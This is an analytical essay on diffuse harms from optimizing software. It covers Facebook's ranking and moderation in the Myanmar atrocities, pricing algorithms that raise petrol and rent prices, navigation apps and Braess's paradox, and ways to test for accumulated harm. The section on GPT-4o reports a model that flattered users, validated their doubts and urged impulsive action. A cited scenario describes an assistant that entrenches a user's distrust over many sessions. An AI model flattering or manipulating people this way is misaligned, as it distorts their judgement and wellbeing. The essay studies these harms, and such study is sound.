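Hatred on Facebook could have spread for three reasons. People deliberately spread it, moderators failed to remove it, and the ranking algorithm may have shown it to more people than would otherwise have seen it. Critics often group all three under "Facebook's role", but a chronological feed would have changed only the third.

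The evidence is by far the strongest for a deliberate campaign. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN set up in 2018 to collect evidence for prosecutions, examined the 43 pages after Facebook had removed them. Its report *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* concludes that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. They often shared creators and administrators, and several sometimes posted identical material within minutes of each other. Dawn reports that the pages also regularly posted from internet addresses the army used. The IIMM gave its analysis to both sides in the genocide case.

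Many of the pages had no visible connection to the army, and some offered celebrity news and popular culture. Facebook had removed 37 of the 43 pages for misrepresenting who ran them. According to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), the investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech over six months, or about 57 a day. The campaign began before the attacks of 25 August and continued while soldiers were burning villages.

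The army had a large audience of its own. By the end of 2017, the Facebook page of the commander-in-chief's office had over 2.7 million followers, in a country with about 18 million Facebook users. The army also bought advertisements, and as many as 700 officers reportedly worked in shifts on its social media operations. None of this required an engagement ranker, since people who followed a gossip page run by the army would also have received its posts in a chronological feed, though perhaps fewer would have scrolled far enough to see each one.

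Some of the propaganda spread through private messages that users forwarded to one another, so no ranking algorithm had to select it. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims would launch a jihad on the 11th. Others warned Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would attack them the same day. Civil society groups suspect that the army started both rumours.

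### Weak moderation

Rio's account of Facebook's moderation is almost as damaging to the company. Facebook hired its first Burmese-language moderator in 2013 and increased the number from two to four in 2015, an election year. By April 2018 it had "dozens". Even with 60, there would have been one moderator for every 300,000 users. One contractor required applicants to have the right to work in Ireland, which mostly limited the job to emigrants who had left Myanmar before Facebook became widespread there.

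Moderators usually took more than 48 hours to remove a post, and by then most of its audience had seen it. Facebook's software found only 13% of the content that the company removed in the last quarter of 2017, and users reported the rest. In May 2017 the company began to delete posts containing *kalar*, a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent. The same letters occur in the Burmese words for chickpea and chair, so Facebook also deleted harmless posts. Wirathu created at least three successive profiles before Facebook banned him permanently in January 2018.

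Moderation is still patchy. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts found between August 2025 and July 2026, all serious enough that international law allows or requires restricting them. More than half targeted the Rohingya.

| Stage | Posts still online |
|---|---|
| When researchers found them | 232 |
| After a month without any action by the researchers | 100 (43%) |
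| After they reported the remaining posts | 97 (42%) |
| After they appealed the rejected reports | 84 (36%) |

Facebook probably removed most of the 132 posts that disappeared in the first month, but some users may have deleted their own. Most of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, which made the researchers wonder whether software was closing reports that nobody had read. They chose the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so the percentages don't describe hate speech in Myanmar as a whole. They also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count. Even so, a system that removes over half of such posts within a month is much better than the one Rio describes.

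K4DM's *Deadly Posts* (2025) reports that since the 2021 military coup, much of the propaganda has targeted the army's opponents, on Telegram, YouTube and TikTok as well as Facebook. Human Rights Myanmar found more hateful posts on Telegram than on Facebook, although it did not design its search to compare the two. Telegram's channels show posts in the order they arrive, so this is further evidence that such material can reach an audience without an engagement ranker. Hostility has also surged in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live, at a time when platforms have cut back their moderation, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026).

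### Amnesty's evidence on ranking

Amnesty International made the most detailed case against the ranker in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted posts expressing hatred of the Rohingya because they attracted engagement, and that Meta owed the survivors compensation. Some of its best evidence came from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. But many of the documents that Amnesty and other critics cite are about places other than Myanmar or years after the violence.

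| Date | Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 onwards | Internal studies indicating that the company's algorithms could cause serious harm | Facebook in general |
| 2016 | A presentation attributing 64% of joins to extremist groups to Facebook's recommendations | Political groups in Germany |
| January 2018 | The change to "meaningful social interactions", which gave comments and shares more weight | All countries, months after the main attacks |
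| August 2019 | A memo stating that recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished | Facebook in general |
| 2020 | A finding that over 70% of one video's views came from automatic suggestion | A video of Wirathu in Myanmar |

None of these documents concerns Myanmar in 2017, though the last comes closest. Facebook had suggested Wirathu's video to most of its viewers after they watched a different video, so they had not gone looking for him. He had been banned for about two years by then, so the finding also reflects badly on Facebook's moderation.

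But the figure of 70% needs a comparison. If automatic suggestions also produced 70% of the views of cookery videos, it would show only that this was how people found videos on Facebook. Establishing that the software favoured hatred would require evidence that it suggested Wirathu's videos more often than equally available videos by other speakers. The finding is also about one video and a feature that chooses the next video, while most of the argument over 2017 is about posts in the main feed.

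Facebook was already ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2017, at the time of the violence in Myanmar, with a score of the kind described earlier. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the company began that year to count an emoji reaction, including an angry face, as five times as valuable as a like. The rule applied in all countries, so if people in Myanmar reacted angrily to posts about the Rohingya, it would have raised those posts in the ranking.

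The campaigners also behaved as if the ranker affected how far their posts spread. Accounts apparently belonging to the army's and Ma Ba Tha's networks used sensational headlines, asked for likes and shares, and tagged many people in one post. Rio thinks they did this to reach more people in the feed. Professional propagandists can be wrong about what works, but these had years to test their methods and strong reasons to notice the results.

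In *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021), Karen Hao reported that in 2015, six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar were legitimate news organisations. In 2016 Facebook opened a programme that shared advertising money with publishers, which let clickbait pages earn money from whatever attracted attention. A year later, only two of the top ten were legitimate. This evidence covers 2017, but it concerns engagement and payments, and clickbait isn't always hateful.

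Audits of Twitter and X, described earlier, found that an engagement ranker promoted angry and hostile political posts. Facebook's ranker probably did something similar in Myanmar. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of ranked and chronological feeds from Myanmar in 2017. One would be hard to make now, because Facebook and the people behind the accounts have removed so much of the material. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification but gave up after months of monitoring, because the platforms disclosed too little. Its researchers noticed that new accounts quickly received recommendations for discriminatory posts after searching for related material, but they did not test this systematically.

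### Studies that found little effect

If Facebook caused violence in Myanmar, places with access to it might have had more violence. Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, tested this using mobile phone coverage as a measure of access, which was reasonable because nearly everyone with internet access used Facebook on a phone. Tähtinen found no general association between access and either the probability or the intensity of ethnic conflict. In the region of the Rohingya crisis, however, suggestive evidence linked access to a slightly higher probability of conflict. In the 2021 version of the paper, Tähtinen had found that access reduced conflict on average, but also reported signs of a possible escalation where ethnic tensions were high.

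The two versions report different average effects, so the average evidently depends on the method. In both, access did not generally increase conflict, though Rakhine may have been different. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook causes violence wherever it is introduced.

The design is less suited to the events of 2017. Senior officers planned the clearance operations, and soldiers attacked villages because Rohingya lived in them, whether or not the villages had a phone signal. If Facebook made the army's supporters in distant cities more willing to accept a massacre, phone coverage in Rakhine would not show that effect. Companies may also have built phone masts first in peaceful or prosperous areas, which could make access look safer than it was. The results could also be biased the other way, because news of an attack gets out more easily where people have phones.

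*Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) reports a 2018 survey of a representative sample of 4,280 people across all 14 of Myanmar's states and regions. Respondents said whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high everywhere, but Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users. Among people who were online, more frequent Facebook users were no more intolerant than the others.

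Samet and colleagues point out that Facebook users were younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population, which may explain why they were more tolerant. Facebook could still have made them less tolerant than they would otherwise have been. For example, if users would have scored 40 on a 100-point scale of intolerance without Facebook, and non-users 60, a 10-point increase caused by Facebook would still leave users 10 points below non-users. The finding about frequent users is a better test because it compares people who are all online, but frequent users may differ from occasional ones in other ways.

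The survey also took place after the violence, and it would miss spillovers. Rio notes that people in Myanmar share what they read with family and friends, so these spillovers could be large.

Samet and colleagues make a better argument from history. The army carried out similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92, long before social media, so it evidently didn't need Facebook to commit atrocities. Religious groups and other offline organisations spread the same hatred. The earlier campaigns drove out roughly 200,000 and 250,000 people, far fewer than in 2017, but the army could have had many reasons for going further the third time.

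Schissler, who has worked with local organisations in Myanmar, thinks the survey addresses the wrong question. Research on genocide has found that perpetrators need not only general hatred but also the rest of the majority to go along. This depends partly on "in-group policing", in which members of a group punish one another for stepping out of line. Schissler argues that Facebook transformed this policing in the five years before the violence by letting people publicly threaten others in their own group. Rio gives the examples of trolls who took over comment sections and of posts that included a critic's photograph and address. A Buddhist with nothing against Muslims might give a tolerant answer to a survey and still not dare to defend them.

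Facebook could plausibly have contributed in this way, and attitude surveys would not detect it. But this mechanism depends on public comments and sharing, which a chronological feed also allows.

As Samet and colleagues also argue, the chief perpetrator was the army and not ordinary people incited by social media. But the court found that civilians had joined the attacks and that Myanmar had done nothing to hold them back. Public opinion therefore mattered both through the people who took part and through the much larger number who approved. Rio observes that the public overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force and thinks that years of propaganda on Facebook helped create this support. That may be right, though state media and sermons carried similar messages.

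In an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, researchers paid a random group of users to deactivate Facebook around the anniversary of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide. Those who left became more hostile to other ethnic groups than those who stayed, according to Reason (2021). The researchers suggested that people who left may have heard mainly from their own group offline. A week without Facebook in a country at peace is very different from Myanmar in 2017, but the result is a further reason for caution because it shows that ethnic hostility can be greater without the feed than with it.

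### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found better evidence of a causal effect in Germany, where attacks on refugees rose sharply as more than a million people sought asylum in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), they counted the anti-refugee posts each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They found that in weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook.

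An invented example shows how the comparison works. Each number is the attacks in a week across a group of towns.

| | Few anti-refugee posts | Many anti-refugee posts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with many Facebook users | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Towns with few Facebook users | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Attacks rise by one even where few people use Facebook, perhaps because a crime in the news has angered people everywhere. The extra three attacks in the other towns might come from Facebook. Comparing the rises also removes the effect of any permanent difference between the towns, such as in poverty.

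People in towns with many Facebook users might still respond more strongly to the news for other reasons. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet was down. The additional attacks disappeared during these outages. Since the outages had nothing to do with refugees, this is good evidence that Facebook itself helped turn hostility into violence.

Like the deactivation experiments, the outages are weaker evidence about ranking because they also cut off sharing, private groups and messages, any of which could help people plan an attack. Perhaps some attackers waited until the service returned.

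### Hate crime in Russia

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) uses an accident in how VK, Russia's largest social network, spread. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 while he was a student at St Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly his fellow students. They invited friends and relatives at home, so VK grew earlier and faster in the towns they came from. The study compares towns that sent more students to the university at the same time as Durov with towns that sent more a few years earlier or later. The two groups of towns should otherwise be similar.

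Wider use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before VK existed. The effect was larger for crimes committed by several people, which suggests that VK helped attackers find one another and organise. A survey also indicated that social media had made young people and those with less education more xenophobic.

The restriction to nationalist cities resembles Tähtinen's result, where the only sign of an increase was in the region with the worst tensions. Such an increase can easily disappear in a national average.

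The hate crime data end before VK introduced a ranked feed in 2016, so social media evidently increased violence in these cities without an engagement ranker. A ranker might have made the violence worse, but the Russian evidence can't show that, and it suggests that switching to a chronological feed would not remove the danger.

### A killing in Ethiopia

In November 2021, during the civil war between Ethiopia's government and Tigrayan forces, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor from the Tigrayan minority, at his home in the city of Bahir Dar. In the weeks before, people had posted his photograph on Facebook, along with where he lived and worked, and accused him of crimes. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts and says Facebook removed one of them only after his father's death.

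In December 2022 he sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor moderated Facebook posts for much of the region. His fellow petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to hire more moderators, stop its algorithms from promoting hatred, and pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. The High Court in Nairobi rejected this argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed, but did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the killing.

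The case could produce evidence that is missing for Myanmar. Meta should have records of how many people saw each post and how many saw it because the ranking algorithm recommended it. If the court orders Meta to disclose these records, the court could compare the posts' actual reach with an estimate of their reach in a chronological feed. The petitioners would still have to address the possibility that the killers already knew where the professor lived.

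If they succeed, they will have shown that particular posts led to a particular death. That harm would be terrible but not diffuse, and a safety test could handle it by tracing a single threat from the person who posted it to the person it endangered.

### A weapon and a climate of hostility

Soldiers under commanders carried out the killings in Rakhine in known villages on known dates, so the killings were not diffuse either. The hostility that preceded them fits the definition much better. It built up over years through thousands of posts, none of which accounts for it alone, and the people it harmed most included many who had never used Facebook. Myanmar therefore involved both a shared harm and a weapon used by an army. The slow rise in danger, followed by a trigger on 25 August, also resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk on a smaller scale.

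This makes Myanmar a poor main example for the argument that feeds can do serious harm while working as designed. The army's campaign was misuse. Weak moderation was closer to a local failure, since Facebook had rules against hate speech but too few people to apply them. An assessor looking for parts that don't do their job could have found this shortage. Only the ranker's contribution would be harm from a feed working as designed, and it has the least evidence. A sceptic could accept everything the court and the UN investigators established, blame the army and the shortage of moderators, and still conclude that engagement ranking is harmless.

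Myanmar is a much better example of the danger of judging a system without considering where people will use it. The same software that mostly irritated Americans was the main source of information in Myanmar, where a minority was persecuted, the army was skilled in propaganda, and almost no moderators could read the posts. An assessor listing possible losses would have had good reason to include ethnic violence after the Mandalay riots of 2014, three years before the massacres.

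The lack of evidence about ranking doesn't show that its contribution was small, and even a small contribution would matter when the harm is this severe. If the ranker accounted for 1% of the 10,000 deaths, it contributed to about 100 deaths. Nobody outside Meta has the data to support or rule out that figure.

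## Other narrow systems with spread-out effects

Evidence about feeds is hard to interpret partly because hostility and sadness have many causes and no natural unit of measurement. Other narrow systems also adjust themselves to raise a single number, and the losses critics attribute to them can often be measured in dollars or minutes. If those systems also cause diffuse harm while working as designed, the problem isn't limited to social media.

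### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers who agree to keep prices high usually break competition law, but pricing software might get the same result without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in simulated markets with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method.

In the main version, two identical firms each choose one of 15 prices in every round, and their programs remember only the two prices from the round before. That makes 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it could charge next, a program stores an estimate of future profit, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each round it updates the estimate it has just used:

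new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs begin by choosing prices at random, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

Once the programs had settled, profits were 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

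Calvano and colleagues tested why neither firm undercut the other by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting lowered the first firm's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a cut, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level.

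Other economists explain the high prices differently. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) argues that Q-learning programs get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting before they learn the value of undercutting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that much simpler software can reach high prices without punishment strategies. Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but a regulator who searched only for such strategies could miss some of the software that raises prices.

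The simulation's main weakness is that its programs learn slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take a petrol station 116 years if it changed its price 20 times a day. Prices start to rise much earlier, and commercial software can learn from past data. But the 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

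### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to report their prices to a public database but don't have to disclose their software, so the researchers searched for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. They tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as having adopted pricing software if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in an article of the same title that about 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when such software became widely available.

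Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a busy station might buy the software but would have raised its margin anyway. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They estimated that the software raised margins by about 15%.

The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some of them adopted the software, but rose by almost 40% if all did. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that competition had weakened. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

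The study can only infer who used the software, and it can't establish whether rivals used the same program. A brand that introduced the software may also have changed its pricing strategy in other ways, and the estimate would then include the effects of those changes too. Even so, this is better causal evidence than exists for most of the harms attributed to feeds.

Slowing the price changes may not help. Since April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre when the rule took effect, with no significant change for diesel. The estimate is provisional because they had only 28 days of data and no unaffected stations for comparison, and war in Iran was disturbing oil prices at the time.

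### RealPage and rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners of large apartment buildings. The US Justice Department alleged that the software had features that limited rent decreases and used confidential data from competing landlords, who also met to discuss it. The programs in Calvano's simulation, by contrast, knew only the prices that rivals charged. Some of the alleged harm in the RealPage case comes from what landlords did, so a different objective for the software wouldn't have removed it.

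Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, to train its models on that data only when it is at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A judge has since approved the deal, according to WSOC-TV. A group of states has argued that its own claims should continue (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

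Tenants sued separately, and in October 2026 a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million with RealPage and landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right.

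The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimate that pricing software cost tenants about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments. In 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average cost of $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used the software. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had set rents independently, which is hard to know because software can also raise rents by showing a landlord that an apartment was underpriced. At the lower estimate, tenants overpaid by $105 million a month, so the settlements would repay less than four months of overpayment.

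### Navigation apps and Braess's paradox

A navigation app sends each driver along the route that looks quickest for them. To save a minute or less, the route may leave a main road and cut through a residential area. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes the resulting noise, pollution and traffic jams for residents, and repair bills for local authorities.

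The drivers can end up worse off too. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. A navigation app can have the same effect by telling everyone about a street that only locals used to know.

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a bridge, which takes one minute for every 50 cars using it, and a ring road, which always takes 25 minutes. One route starts with its bridge and the other ends with its bridge. If 500 drivers take each route, every trip lasts 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. Then an app starts suggesting a back street that links the two bridges in two minutes. The first driver to use it gets across in 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 minutes. If everyone uses it, all 1,000 cars cross both bridges and the trip takes 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 minutes. Nobody gains by going back to an old route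 alone, because that would take 20 + 25 = 45 minutes.

The table assumes that drivers without the app still divide evenly between the old routes.

| Share using the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 20% | 26 minutes | 37 minutes | 34.8 minutes |
| 50% | 32 minutes | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| All | 42 minutes | – | 42 minutes |

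An engineer who compared drivers with and without the app would find that it saved time at every stage, even as it made the average trip longer. Small trials of feeds are misleading in the same way when people affect one another, because they also miss the overall effect.

Real road networks don't always behave like this. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) simulated drivers in Pasadena, California, leaving a freeway for local roads. This can relieve the freeway, but streets with traffic lights and stop signs handle the cars less efficiently. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that as more drivers used navigation services, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads, but the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. Earlier studies it reviews found fewer accidents in some cases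 and longer journeys in others, so the net effect on a city could well be beneficial.

### Cleaner examples than social media

| System | Main form of harm | Best estimate | Evidence that the software caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol pricing | Summed: drivers pay slightly more | Margins up about 15%, or almost 40% where all local rivals adopt | Real prices, though the researchers inferred who adopted |
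| Rent-setting | Summed: tenants pay more each month | $25 to $70 a month | Economic models, and lawsuits that ended without a ruling on the facts |
| Navigation apps | Shared: busier streets for residents and other drivers | No agreed figure | Simulations and local cases |

Rent software could also cause rare but severe harm if the extra $25 or $70 led some families to lose their homes. Neither estimate includes those cases.

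The petrol study is the clearest example of the three. The loss is small and measurable, the software probably caused it, and it didn't require a malfunction. The simulated markets also show why a test for spreading failures would miss this kind of loss. When Calvano and colleagues disturbed one firm's price, prices returned to their high level within a few rounds. An engineer looking for tight coupling could reasonably call that resilience, but that stability keeps customers paying too much.

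A critic might reply that overcharging isn't much like the harm people fear from feeds, because station owners gain the money drivers lose, whereas nobody gains the sleep a teenager loses. Competition authorities also already deal with high prices, so perhaps a permit for narrow AI doesn't need to. These objections bear on whether a safety criterion should count drivers' losses, but they don't show that the coupling test can detect those losses.

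### Flattery by a general assistant

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the general-purpose model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Part of the cause resembles ranking for engagement. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this score and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the effect of the main score that had kept flattery in check. The tests before release looked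 good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One flattering answer is harmless, but someone who is told every day for a year that they are right may be harmed in a way that ratings of single answers can't measure.

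Researchers have started to measure flattery over longer exchanges. *SPINE* (2026) tests models under pressure for up to 25 turns, compared with five in one earlier benchmark. Training can also unintentionally make flattery worse. A *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can increase flattery and reduce accuracy.

The best evidence on how flattery affects people's decisions is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI model. The model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's first inclination than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked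 to the model ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the model to flatter more, this convergence shrank, but opinions still didn't move further apart than they did without AI. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful. Apparently they took in the information and discounted the praise. A comparison with 102 other models showed no trend towards more flattery over time.

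These were short conversations about the kinds of decisions economists study, and most had little to do with the participant's own life. Conlon and Schwardmann cite another experiment, in which people were less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a flattering model than after talking to one designed not to flatter. That experiment doesn't show whether they would have been better off with no AI. Neither result shows what a year of daily flattery would do.

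GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, so its flattery didn't come from being narrow. A ranker and a general assistant can both drift towards what people approve of in the moment, and limiting a system to one task neither creates nor removes that tendency. The two could fall in the same tier on Aguirre's scale, since each may be strong in only one of his three properties.

### Four shared features

All of these systems optimize for a target that a computer can measure, such as profit, travel time, clicks or approval. Each can cause harm that the target doesn't measure, or that even improves the measured result. Very large numbers of people use these systems or live with their effects. The systems also adjust continuously, through new data or frequent updates, so a harmful version can emerge without anyone choosing it.

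A phone keyboard that suggests the next word has all four features too. Its developers can measure how often people accept a suggestion. It is on billions of phones, and it adapts to what people type. It also has a downside outside the target. In a 2020 experiment by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, people who had predictive text wrote shorter picture captions with fewer unexpected words. But anyone seriously hurt by a keyboard would be hard to find, and the total harm from slightly duller text messages is small.

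The keyboard is probably harmless because people usually know what they want to say before the suggestion appears, and they can easily ignore a bad one. Its developers can also raise the acceptance rate by predicting better, without making anyone's writing worse. A petrol station with fixed costs and sales can raise its profit only if drivers pay more. Feeds and assistants fall between the two, because a company can win more clicks or approval either by serving people better or by exploiting their weaknesses. The four features are therefore a reason to investigate a system, but they can't show that it does harm. An investigator would also need to know how far the target can rise without leaving someone else worse off.

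## Tests and rules that count accumulated harm

A safety test that checks each video in a feed against a list of banned material could pass a feed that shows a depressed teenager hundreds of sad videos in a row. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that much AI safety testing has this weakness. If testers sample a system's outputs and find nothing unacceptable, they still can't conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. Li and colleagues call this mistake "trajectory neglect", in which people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use because they concentrate on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

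Li and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant whose user keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider other interpretations. The researchers offer this as a scenario to investigate and don't say how often it happens.

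They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. First, it has no striking moment. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of independent judgement leaves no similar record. Second, it is hard to attribute. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Third, it is hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point, a period and a size of change that matters, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

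Li and colleagues want testers to assess systems over whole histories of use. Testers would vary how often a user repeats a request, the order in which the user reveals information, the pauses between sessions and whether the system's memory is on. They would check whether the system corrects a bad pattern or continues it. Simulated users are good enough for this, but only studies of people can show that people were harmed. Those studies need a survey at the start, repeated surveys afterwards and, where possible, random assignment.

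One trial they cite, by Fang and colleagues, shows why random assignment matters. It followed people who used a chatbot for four weeks and randomly assigned the mode and type of conversation. Neither had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been doing worse to begin with. Another cited study, which lasted three weeks, found that repeated use of a flattering assistant affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions.

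Li and colleagues also want developers to state what their evidence covers, including the populations studied and the length of follow-up. A product sold for regular personal advice would need some evidence about sustained use, while a tool for an isolated task would need much less. They propose this in response to the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products.

The thesis is about evidence, so it holds whether or not sustained use turns out to be harmful. That makes it hard to dispute but less useful to a government, because almost no product comes with proof that ten years of use is harmless. A regulator would still need a way to choose which systems to study.

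### Four tests to add to coupling

After tracing how failures spread, an assessor could ask how far a system's target differs from what people value. A company could partly answer this from its own records by comparing, for each release in the past year, the change in viewing time with the change in users' reported satisfaction. If the two nearly always rose together, the gap is small. But users' satisfaction doesn't cover losses to anyone else. A petrol station owner may be satisfied with software that overcharges drivers, so the assessor also has to look at people who never chose the system.

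Exposure is the number of people affected multiplied by the time each spends with the system. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts the number of TikTok users in the European Union at 170 million. If each watched for half an hour a day, the total would be about 31 billion hours a year. The larger the exposure, the smaller the effect that is worth looking for, though a large exposure isn't itself evidence of harm.

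Another test is to switch the system off and see whether the effects disappear. If a feed adds 0.01 SD of hostility each month, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated hostility fades before the next month, the level approaches 0.01/*f* SD.

| Share that fades each month | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 5% | 0.01 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.19 SD |
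| None | 0.01 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.60 SD |

These figures are invented, but a one-month trial would give the same result in all three cases. Researchers could tell the cases apart by running the trial for longer, or by switching the feed off and surveying people again later. The experiment on X suggested that an effect may persist after the ranker is switched off, through the accounts a person follows.

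The last test is whether outsiders can measure the outcome. The public database of German petrol prices let economists study pricing software without the sellers' cooperation, but nobody outside Meta can do anything similar for Myanmar in 2017. Researchers can learn something by opening their own accounts. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which a few sad videos on an account set up as a child's led to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in under an hour. This is good evidence of what the feed will offer, but it can't show how the videos affect a child, because no child was watching.

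### Holdout groups

Platforms can already measure slow effects with a holdout group. This is a random sample of users, often about 1%, whom the company keeps on an older version while everyone else receives each new release. After a year, the difference between the two groups is the combined effect of everything the company changed.

This can detect harm that ordinary testing misses. Suppose a company makes 100 changes in a year and each makes users 0.001 SD more hostile. By the formula used earlier for trials with two equal groups, detecting the effect of one change would take 15.7 million people per group. Detecting the combined effect of 0.1 SD would take only 1,570 per group. An engineer who tests each change separately could therefore approve all 100 in good faith.

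Long experiments can also produce different results from short ones. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora to hear more or fewer advertisements for 21 months. A one-month experiment would have found listeners only a third as sensitive to advertising, because some took a long time to cut back on listening or leave.

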